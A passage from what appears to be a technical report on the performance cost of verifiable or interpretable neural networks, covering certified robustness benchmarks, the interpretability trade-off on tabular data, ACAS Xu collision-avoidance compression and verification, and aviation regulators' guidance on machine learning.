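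The "about 0" entries reflect the verifier's limits as well as the networks. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and stopped after it proved none of the first ten robust. The adversarially trained networks may be robust on many images, but an auditor with the same time limit would have no proof of it.

The loss also depends heavily on the property and the data. With the same architecture and certified method, clean accuracy on MNIST fell by 0.3 points for changes of up to 0.1 and by 0.8 points for changes of up to 0.3. On Tiny ImageNet it fell by 12 points for changes of only 1/255. In 2018, Gowal's team tested a thousand-class version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Clean accuracy fell from 51% to 16%, and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer on only 6% of images.

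Some changes that make a network easier to verify barely reduce its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues could prove an adversarially trained MNIST network robust on only 19 of 100 images, even with an hour for each. They then encouraged small weights during training and removed those closest to zero. With these changes, the verifier proved the network robust on 89% of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

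### When the sign reverses

At 8/255, the large binarized network had a verified accuracy of 22.55%, slightly higher than the ReLU network of the same layout, so binarizing appears to improve performance by this measure. The unsettled images and the small test sample could affect this result, but a simpler explanation is that better ReLU networks already existed than the one used in this comparison.

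Gowal and colleagues had trained the same large layout using interval bounds, reaching 41.77% clean accuracy and 27.67% verified accuracy, both higher than the binarized network's. Their small network reached 27.07% verified accuracy, compared with 18.93% for the small binarized one. Their verifier had ten minutes per image instead of two, but the extra time probably wasn't decisive. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) reports provable accuracies of 24.9% and 25.2% for two other ReLU networks at 8/255, using a fast bounding method without an exhaustive search. With these baselines, the ReLU networks are ahead again.

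The time budget can also change which network has the higher verified accuracy. At 8/255, the penalty for unstable neurons lowered the clean accuracy of Xiao's small ReLU network from 50.69% to 40.45%, but raised its verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. Most of that gain came from the two-minute limit. The verifier and the attacks showed that the network without the penalty was robust on at most 31.28% of images, and the network with it on at most 22.74%. With unlimited time, the network without the penalty might therefore have had higher verified accuracy as well as higher clean accuracy.

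Even among binarized networks, the best one depends on whether clean or verified accuracy is used. The large network trained for changes of 2/255 had the highest clean accuracy, 47.35%, and a verified accuracy of 30.49% at 2/255. The small network trained for changes of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of only 37.75%, but its verified accuracy at 2/255 was higher, at 32.18%. Using the small network in the comparison reduces the ReLU network's lead in verified accuracy from 15.4 points to 13.8.

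### Costs in compute, memory and labour

A designer who won't accept a lower score can express the tax as extra resources. The tax is then the minimum amount of a resource needed to reach a given score with an auditable network, divided by the minimum needed if any network is allowed. The factor of 100 to 1,000 for sparse transformers is such a ratio. The ratio has no finite value when no auditable network reaches the score, so it works best where the loss of performance is small.

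Training time is the easiest resource to record. On one graphics card, a pass through the MNIST training images took Gowal's team 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An older method of training for provable robustness took two minutes. These three methods took about 2, 6 and 80 times as long as ordinary training. The interval method produced better verified accuracy than the slowest method in most settings. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) reports graphics memory as a multiple of what ordinary training needs.

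The sign can depend on the unit. Lazarus and Kochenderfer's larger binarized game-playing networks, for example, needed extra layers but far less memory.

Engineering time may be the largest cost in practice, but researchers rarely record it. Mao's team found mistakes in existing training code, such as networks updating their batch normalization statistics at the wrong moment. They note that most researchers would be unlikely to find these mistakes, because that requires reading each implementation carefully.

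### The case that there is often no cost

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that for structured data with meaningful features, complex models often predict no better than simple ones. Here, unlike in the audits above, a person checks the model by reading it, so the audit is limited by that person's time and patience.

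One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does. Rudin also argues that being able to read a model helps analysts find errors in their data, and that correcting these errors can improve accuracy more than changing the algorithm would.

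Published comparisons may also be biased. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to leave out strong baselines and unfavourable datasets, and to tune their own method more than competing ones. In papers that propose complex models, this would exaggerate the advantage of complexity. The same incentive affects papers that propose checkable models, so it does not favour one side in general.

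*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. If many models of a given type are almost as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Suppose that one in 10,000 complex models is nearly optimal, and that 50,000 simple models are no worse on average than complex models drawn at random. The chance that at least one of the simple models is nearly optimal is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>50,000</sup>, or about 99.3%.

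The weak point is the assumption that simple models are no worse than random draws. This is plausible for noisy data, such as records of who repaid a loan, because much of the outcome is unpredictable and many different models come close to the best possible accuracy. It is much less plausible for photographs, where a short list of rules about individual pixels is very unlikely to recognize a dog. The theorem also shows only that a good simple model exists, and finding it can take a lot of computation.

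Recent benchmarks support the claim for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned both groups extensively, training models 68,500 times in total, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

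### Where a cost remains

Other evidence shows that a small loss in performance is common even on tabular data. In *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* (2022), Sofie Goethals and colleagues compared the best opaque model with the best readable one on 90 classification datasets. They scored the models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They found a trade-off on 69% of the datasets, but it was usually small and was very large on only a few. The complexity of the data's pattern and the amount of noise explained much of the variation. They also trained readable models to imitate the best opaque model, which sometimes narrowed the gap.

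This result conflicts with Rudin's less than the trade-off on 69% of datasets suggests. A difference of half a point in F1 may not matter to a bank, and chance alone will put the opaque model ahead on some datasets. The few large gaps matter more, because they mean that a designer can't rule out a loss of performance without training both kinds of model on the data in question.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how simple the readable model has to be. Leblanc and Germain's five-line formula for house prices was clearly less accurate than a larger network trained by the same method. Additive models are much less restrictive, since each feature can have a curve of any shape. A benchmark on which additive models lose no accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how much a very short formula would lose.

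The disagreement is mainly about images, sound and text, where single inputs such as pixels mean little by themselves. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A person can follow the comparison, but an ordinary convolutional network still computes the features being compared. Such a classifier could therefore pass an audit by reading and still be as hard to verify formally as the network it replaces. The CIFAR-10 figures above are more relevant to audits by proof, and they show a substantial loss of performance.

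### The "trust tax" as a model of method

Kandakatla (2026), in *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness*, measured time, energy, money and accuracy for two defences on a single graphics card. The defences were adversarial training and differentially private training, which are training methods rather than architectures. Differentially private training clips each training example's influence and adds noise, which limits how much the finished network can reveal about any one example.

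| Task and defence | Cost compared with ordinary training | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 4.07 times | 60.2% accuracy under attack |
| CIFAR-10, private | 3.55 times | clean accuracy falls from 86.7% to 56.4% |
| Shop sales (tabular), private | 2.96 times | error rises by 31.2% |
| Film-review sentiment (text), adversarial | about 1.0 times | none reported |

The method has several strengths. Each comparison keeps the data, architecture and hardware the same, the results are averages over three training runs (excluding two failed baseline runs), and the code is public. The method also reports accuracy and computation separately. A single combined figure would hide that stricter privacy settings lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.4% to 45.9% but left computation at about 3.5 times that of ordinary training.

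The baselines are weaker. A well-tuned ordinary ResNet-18, the network used in the CIFAR-10 tests, usually exceeds 93% accuracy, so the 86.7% baseline probably understates the accuracy lost. The multipliers also depend on how efficiently the ordinary training runs. Each adversarial training step included a ten-step attack, which should multiply the gradient calculations by about eleven, yet the measured training time only quadrupled. Something else, such as loading the data, may have taken up much of the baseline's time. Kandakatla suggests that the attack added almost no time on the text task because the model was small, but that model, with 66 million parameters, was the largest of the three.

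The 60.2% accuracy under attack does not prove robustness either. It was measured with the same kind of attack used in training, and Kandakatla expects stronger attacks to lower it. The best adversarially trained CNN7 in Mao's benchmark reached 42.48% against a stronger set of attacks with the same permitted change, although the architectures differ. A study of auditability would also have to run a verifier and count its running time as overhead.

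Kandakatla attributes much of the overhead to graphics processors, which handle large matrix multiplications better than clipping individual examples. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for part of the overhead of sparse transformers. The overhead may therefore be smaller on a different kind of chip, so anyone reporting it should name the hardware.

### A decisive comparison

No one appears to have published a comparison that would settle how much performance a checkable architecture loses. The comparison would need at least one image dataset and one tabular dataset, because the answer probably differs between them. The researchers would have to choose the properties and scores before training anything, since a later choice could reverse the result.

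Every architecture would need equally careful tuning. In CTBENCH, better tuning and corrected code raised the verified accuracy of plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 52.85% to 55.99%. That 3.1-point gain is larger than the 2.75-point lead that made binarized networks look better at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.3, the lead of the best newer method over plain interval training shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15 once both had the same treatment.

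A comparison between architectures should not require matching layouts, because a binarized network has far less capacity than a ReLU network with the same number of neurons, as the game-playing results showed. A fairer rule would set a common limit on memory or inference time and let the designers of each architecture choose the best layout within it. Any rounding of the inputs would count as part of the network, because it can affect accuracy too.

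The researchers would then test each architecture with the best current verifier for its class, such as alpha-beta-CROWN for ReLU networks and a solver that handles counts directly for binarized ones. The verifiers would run on computers of equal price with the same time limit per image, including setup. Reporting results at several limits, say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, would let readers find the performance loss at the limit they can use. Reporting the images each verifier couldn't settle in time separately would give lower and upper bounds on each network's true robustness.

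The researchers would find the first term of the formula by training the best unrestricted network they could, both with and without adversarial training. This would separate the performance lost by making a network robust from the performance lost by making that robustness provable. They would also need several training runs per network and the full test set of 10,000 images, which would reduce the margin of error for a verified accuracy near 25% to about 0.8 points.

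Such a study is feasible. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a standard-width ReLU network to VNN-COMP for changes of 2/255, and verification reached the 1,000-second limit on 6.58% of 10,000 images. Those images alone took about 7.6 days of computing on one machine. Thirty networks of similar difficulty would take roughly eight months on one machine, or about eight days on thirty machines.

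## What does aircraft collision avoidance show?

In aircraft collision avoidance, making decisions checkable has mainly required more memory and hardware, and seems to have reduced the quality of those decisions very little. The evidence is unusually direct because one system, ACAS Xu, exists as lookup tables, neural networks and hybrids of the two. The tables give the intended output at every point on a grid of situations, so researchers can count another version's errors on that grid exactly.

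### The system and its tables

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the "intruder", is nearby, the system issues one of five advisories each second: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the advisory on seven values: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

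The developers calculated a score for each advisory in each situation, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly left a table of 120 million states, which still needed more than 2 GB. An ordinary computer can hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version below about 120 MB that could run on existing equipment.

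The system needs the scores as well as the best advisory. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each advisory's scores over several possible situations, weighted by probability. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be in two positions. In the first, turning left scores 10 and not turning scores 9. In the second, turning left scores 0 and not turning scores 8. Not turning has the better average, 8.5 against 5, but a system that stored only the best advisory for each position would have a tie. The system also combines scores when there are several intruders.

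The lookup tables are the official form of the system. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes them as certified and as the exact logic used in operation, citing ED-275, a 2020 standard from the European body EUROCAE. The five tables, one for each previous advisory, have nearly 90 million states and take up 944 MB each. The neural versions come from research on an earlier prototype. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) still presented a "pathway" towards certifying them.

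### Compressing the table into 45 networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. For decision trees of up to 100 MB, the figure was more than 6%.

The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can change which one the network picks. With ordinary training, the network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turns. Julian and colleagues then gave extra weight to errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised the share to 90–94%.

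The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. Each covers one previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost. It takes the other five values as inputs and outputs five scores. In the version that verification researchers use, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB. Julian and colleagues compared their final set of small networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters:

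| Result | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | 1,472 | 1,451 |
| Probability of an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Probability of reversing a turn | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Probability of a premature "clear of conflict" between alerts | 9.7% | 8.0% |

The difference in near collisions is small enough to be chance. The networks also ran about 3% faster than the table.

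These averages don't show where the networks and tables disagree. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the current tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where they advise a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the prototype had 120 million states in total and the current tables have about 449 million. A different advisory also isn't necessarily dangerous, because the network may only be advising a weak turn instead of a strong one. But the overall agreement rate is a poor measure of agreement in the situations that matter most, because "clear of conflict" covers so many of the states.

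### What verification found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of the 45 networks. Six properties held on every network they tested. These included two stating that the networks never answer "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. The other four had mixed results:

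| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | held on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | timed out on the one network tested |
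| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated on the one network tested |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real error. The network's output differed from the table's, and the same problem had already appeared in simulations.

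The proofs for property 1 alone took about four and a half days of computing time. By 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN could settle each competition problem about these networks in under two minutes. For networks of this size, verification time is no longer a strong reason to choose a simpler architecture.

Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the tables. Property 8 held, which confirms that the compression had introduced the error. Four of the others failed on at least one table. For example, property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and two of the five tables violate it. Katz and colleagues had proved that property on a single network, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But the tables and the written properties can't both define correct behaviour, because a network that copied the tables perfectly would violate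 some of the properties.

### Collisions over a whole flight

All ten properties concern a single advisory, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with a simple model of flight. They assumed generous conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

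The researchers started from every state in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, then worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. If a path reached back beyond the system's range of about 60,760 feet (18.5 km), the system had failed to prevent that collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each suspected collision on the original networks without rounding.

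The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but it was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran did not run the same test on the tables, so compression may not have caused every failure. The slow aircraft in the first case might have collided even with a perfect copy of the table.

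Ordinary simulation also found some of these failures, but not the more extreme ones. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation changed.

Bak and Tran could prove the system safe for only part of its operating range. Under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs prevents every collision they considered when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes on a large server. They found a failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

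Bak and Tran's method runs the networks without analysing their neurons, so it would work equally well with GELU, ReLU or step neurons. When a controller has only a few inputs, rounding them can make the controller checkable without restricting its architecture. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to reduce a controller's performance only slightly in most cases.

### Safety nets

A safety net combines a network with the part of the table that the network gets wrong. Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. Engineers build and use it as follows:

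1. They divide the possible situations into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table.
3. If the verifier can't prove this, they store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system uses the stored entries when the situation falls in one of those boxes, and the network everywhere else.

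The combined system therefore matches the table everywhere. A poor network or a weak verifier makes the stored part larger without making the system less correct.

The 2021 study, as summarized by Christensen and colleagues, fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate verifier checked them first, and complete verifiers such as Reluplex handled those it could not resolve. For the two best designs, the network matched the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, leaving 4% to 5% for the table. The stored entries took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

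The memory reported for the networks, 122 MB and 218 MB, is hard to believe. The first design has layers of 50 neurons, as do the 45 prototype networks, which together need less than 3 MB. The correct unit may be kilobytes. Boniol and colleagues cite a different figure from a 2023 thesis, at least 65 MB for a network with its safety net, so it is unclear how much memory the original design saves.

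Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Instead of verifying boxes, they ran the networks on every grid point and stored each one where the advisory was wrong. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. The last row of this table is a calculation from the number of grid points, not a result from the paper:

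| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 µs | 46 µs |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

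Both safety nets would fit on current hardware, since recent flight management computers have up to 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues report a memory reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for turns and slightly more than one for climbs and descents. But they compare their simplified systems with the full system, whose tables need 4 GiB. Their networks output only the best advisory, so a plain table for the same job needs one byte per grid point. Both safety nets use more memory than such tables would. A more compact file format could shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, although a plain table could also be packed more tightly.

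The experiment shows that an imperfect network can be part of a system with no errors on its grid. In a small comparison of activation functions, ReLU generally left fewer errors to store than GELU or leaky ReLU, perhaps because the correct advisory changes in sudden steps. Choosing a piecewise-linear network over a smooth one therefore did not reduce performance on this task.

### Decision diagrams

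Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a neural network by converting each one into a decision diagram, the flowchart of yes-or-no tests described earlier. They encoded each state in 30 bits, with neighbouring values of a variable differing in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches can merge. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the tests. For one table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

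They turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables. They also measured running times on a desktop computer and on small circuit boards, including the BeagleBone Green.

| | Tables | Networks | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 4,720 MB | about 2.5 MB | 11.9 MB |
| Match the tables exactly | yes | no | yes |
| Keep a score for each advisory | yes | yes | no |
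| Average time, desktop | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.5 µs |
| Longest time, desktop | 8.0 ms | 3.0 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Average time, small board | too large to load | 514 µs | 7.4 µs |
| Longest time, small board | too large to load | 16.4 ms | 5.8 ms |

At 12 MB, the diagrams are about 400 times smaller than the tables, partly because they omit the scores. A table with only the best advisory, at one byte per state, would need about 450 MB, so merging branches accounts for a factor of about 38. The diagrams are almost five times larger than the networks, but still far below the prototype developers' target of 120 MB.

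The running times need some caution because the shortest time for a network on the desktop, 9 nanoseconds, is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications involved. Some queries probably never reached a network. Every measured time is still far below the one second between advisories, so the diagrams' speed would matter mainly on slow processors or when the system has to consider many intruders and possible positions.

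Diagrams also make properties easy to check. A program combines the system's diagram with one for the property, and the result is empty if no state violates the property. Boniol and colleagues used this method on a property that compares two inputs, and proved for all five tables that the advisory is "clear of conflict" if a slower intruder approaches from behind.

The main drawback is the loss of the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't handle several intruders at once. Without scores, the system also can't average over uncertain sensor readings in the way Julian and colleagues describe. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation because their networks learn only the best advisory. Adding the scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make them much larger. The exact diagrams therefore give up some functionality, although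 they lose no accuracy for a single intruder at a known position.

### A binarized controller

Only one experiment with ACAS Xu measures how much step neurons would reduce performance. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) trained binarized versions of the controller and tested them on part of property 10. They simplified the task by fixing both aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost.

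| Network | Training loss | Verification time | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,203 | 41.4 s | holds |
| Binarized, 8-bit inputs | 1,634 | 5.7 s | holds |
| Binarized, full-precision inputs | 2,174 | 2.4 s | violated |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer report that verification was about 20 times faster, but that figure comes from the network that violated the property. Finding one counterexample can be much easier than proving that none exists. For the binarized network that satisfied the property, verification was about seven times faster and the loss was 36% higher.

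Lazarus and Kochenderfer do not report how often that network chose the wrong advisory or how many collisions it caused in simulation, so it is unclear how much worse its decisions were. They also warn that rounding the inputs can significantly change the controller's behaviour, and say they only wanted to measure the speed of verification. The comparison covered one query and used older verifiers, so it gives little reason to binarize this controller today.

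### What engineers paid

The original lookup tables for ACAS Xu were both the most accurate version of the system and the easiest to check. Anyone can look up an entry, and a program can check whether a property holds in all 449 million states. But the tables were large, and developers turned to neural networks to avoid the expense of new certified hardware. Keeping the tables for their auditability therefore requires nearly 5 GB of memory and the hardware to hold it.

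Decision diagrams reduce the extra memory needed for a checkable system to about 9 MB more than the networks use, but they discard the scores. The networks are attractive mainly because they keep the scores in very little memory. In the developers' simulations, the networks also caused no more near collisions than the table, so there is no sign that making the table checkable made its decisions worse. An aircraft with enough memory for the full tables would have little reason to use a network.

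### Why perception is different

This result depends on having a table. ACAS Xu has few inputs, and its developers could calculate the intended advisory for every point on the grid. They could also train and test a network on the whole table, so the network did not need to handle unfamiliar cases correctly. A network that detects runways or pedestrians in camera images has to work on images that nobody has labelled, and there are far too many possible images to list in a table.

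A safety net can't fill this gap because it needs a correct answer to fall back on, and a decision diagram has nothing to compress. Engineers can still write rules, and *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) shows how to enforce some of them by adding a final layer that reranks the network's outputs whenever their order breaks a rule. The layer works with any architecture and added less than a millisecond in the paper's tests on standard datasets. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties are rules of this kind.

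Leino and colleagues point out that safety rules often state only what a network must not do. One ACAS Xu rule forbids the network from ranking "clear of conflict" first when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but it doesn't specify which way to turn, so the network has to learn that from the lookup table. For a network that takes camera images, it is hard even to state when such a rule applies. In ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, but no one knows how to define "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixel values.

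## What do regulators ask for, and what have approved systems used?

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about a network's data, performance and behaviour, and let the applicant choose the architecture. None of their guidance so far appears to require less evidence for a network built from binary neurons, logic gates or ReLUs. The clearest case of a company restricting a network so that its decisions could be checked comes from credit scoring, which is regulated but not safety-critical.

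### What EASA asks applicants to show

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, bases its machine learning guidance on the fact that the usual methods for checking software don't work on neural networks. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement, and that coverage is uninformative because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

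A discrete architecture, such as a logic gate network, would solve only part of this. Engineers could count how many gates their tests had switched both on and off. But training picks the gates, so engineers couldn't trace them back to requirements any better than they can trace weights.

EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives. The last column below is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections, not part of EASA's guidance.

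| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Would a checkable architecture help? |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are complete, correct and correctly labelled | no |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets its performance targets on independent data | no, and it may lower performance |
| LM-04 | There are numerical limits on how much worse it does on new inputs | slightly |
| LM-06 | Converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it | yes, if it runs entirely on whole numbers |
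| Robustness | Small changes and unusual conditions don't cause failures | yes, for changes that someone can define exactly |

A binarized network could in theory make LM-04 easier to meet. By a standard result in learning theory, if a designer uses n random examples to choose one of N possible networks, the chosen network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most √((ln N + 3)/(2n)), with 95% confidence. A layout with 1,000 binary weights allows 2<sup>1,000</sup> networks, so with 100,000 examples the margin is 5.9 percentage points. With 16-bit weights, the same layout allows 2<sup>16,000</sup> networks, and the margin grows to 23.6 points.

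However, engineers can get a smaller margin by testing the finished network on fresh data. N is then 1, and 10,000 test examples give a margin of 1.2 points for any architecture. Both calculations assume that the examples are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet in service. That assumption is the hard part to justify, regardless of architecture.

Explainability is the objective that comes closest to favouring a type of network. EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors, who need to justify and debug the network, from explanations for pilots and controllers, who need to know how far to rely on its output. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants may meet this objective with a more interpretable architecture, but they may also apply heatmaps to an ordinary network or extract rules from it. If full insight into the network isn't possible, EASA expects additional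 safety measures. A more interpretable network might need fewer of those measures, although the guidance doesn't specify any reduction.

Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* reports that industry and NASA experts on a panel said regulations require the flight crew to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily how the AI inside it works.

### Why the two highest levels are closed

EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components below assurance levels A and B, and only if developers train the network on labelled examples before deployment. The network has to meet the full requirements of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

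As worded, the exclusion covers every network at levels A and B, even one whose behaviour a verifier has completely proved, although a proof would be most valuable at those levels. At levels C and D, an applicant may be able to satisfy the regulator with test results. This removes much of the reason to give up performance for a checkable architecture.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed a different dividing line, based on complexity. Sufficiently simple networks would be allowed up to level A, while complex networks would not yet qualify. A simple network would take a few sensor readings with known ranges as inputs, and no images. The applicant would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data.

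This proposal would give a network credit for being small, and the activation function would matter much less. Dense testing works equally well with GELU and step neurons. Cofer also suggests rounding each input to a value from the training data, which works equally well with both and resembles what Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu.

Research on level A has begun in the United States. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by GE researchers for the FAA, bases its approach on the "Overarching Properties". A system has these properties if its specified behaviour is the right one, it carries out that behaviour correctly, and nothing else in it could have an unacceptable effect on safety. None of the three refers to a type of architecture, although a formal proof could serve as evidence for the second.

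### Where the European rules stand in December 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a draft rule for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It responds to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second NPA would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

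EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asia-Pacific regulators that September. The paper listed a proposed third issue of EASA's guidance, the Concept Paper, but not the second NPA. EASA published the proposed issue in June and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present.

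The guidance includes symbolic AI, so it covers some readable systems, but EASA has not announced lighter requirements for them. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the requirements will depend on how much authority the system has and how badly a failure would affect safety (*Navigating the Runway*). Both criteria concern the system's use, so a binarized network and a transformer with the same job would be in the same category.

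The industry standard meant to supply the details is also late. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

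The first edition will cover only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, at assurance levels up to C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group had not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels, A and B. The edition's stated scope does not distinguish between activation functions.

EASA has been handling early applications by writing conditions for each project. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year, but there is no public sign that they arrived. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved system and describes AI for assisting aircrew as something developers are exploring. In late 2024, *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, found that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

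### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. If existing requirements don't fit a new technology, the applicant and the FAA can agree on a way to show compliance and record it in an issue paper. The FAA intends to gain experience with less critical functions before moving to more critical ones (FAA, 2024 slides). At first, the FAA will consider only networks that stay fixed after training.

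The best-documented case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests a good altitude to the pilot. It has assurance level D because it only gives advice. Collins described the network, its permitted operating conditions, and its training data and process, and submitted test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

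The agreement settles how to show compliance but doesn't approve a product. It took more than a year of work with the FAA, Kyle Ford of Collins said at a conference panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). The function wasn't a new capability, and Collins built this version to test the certification process.

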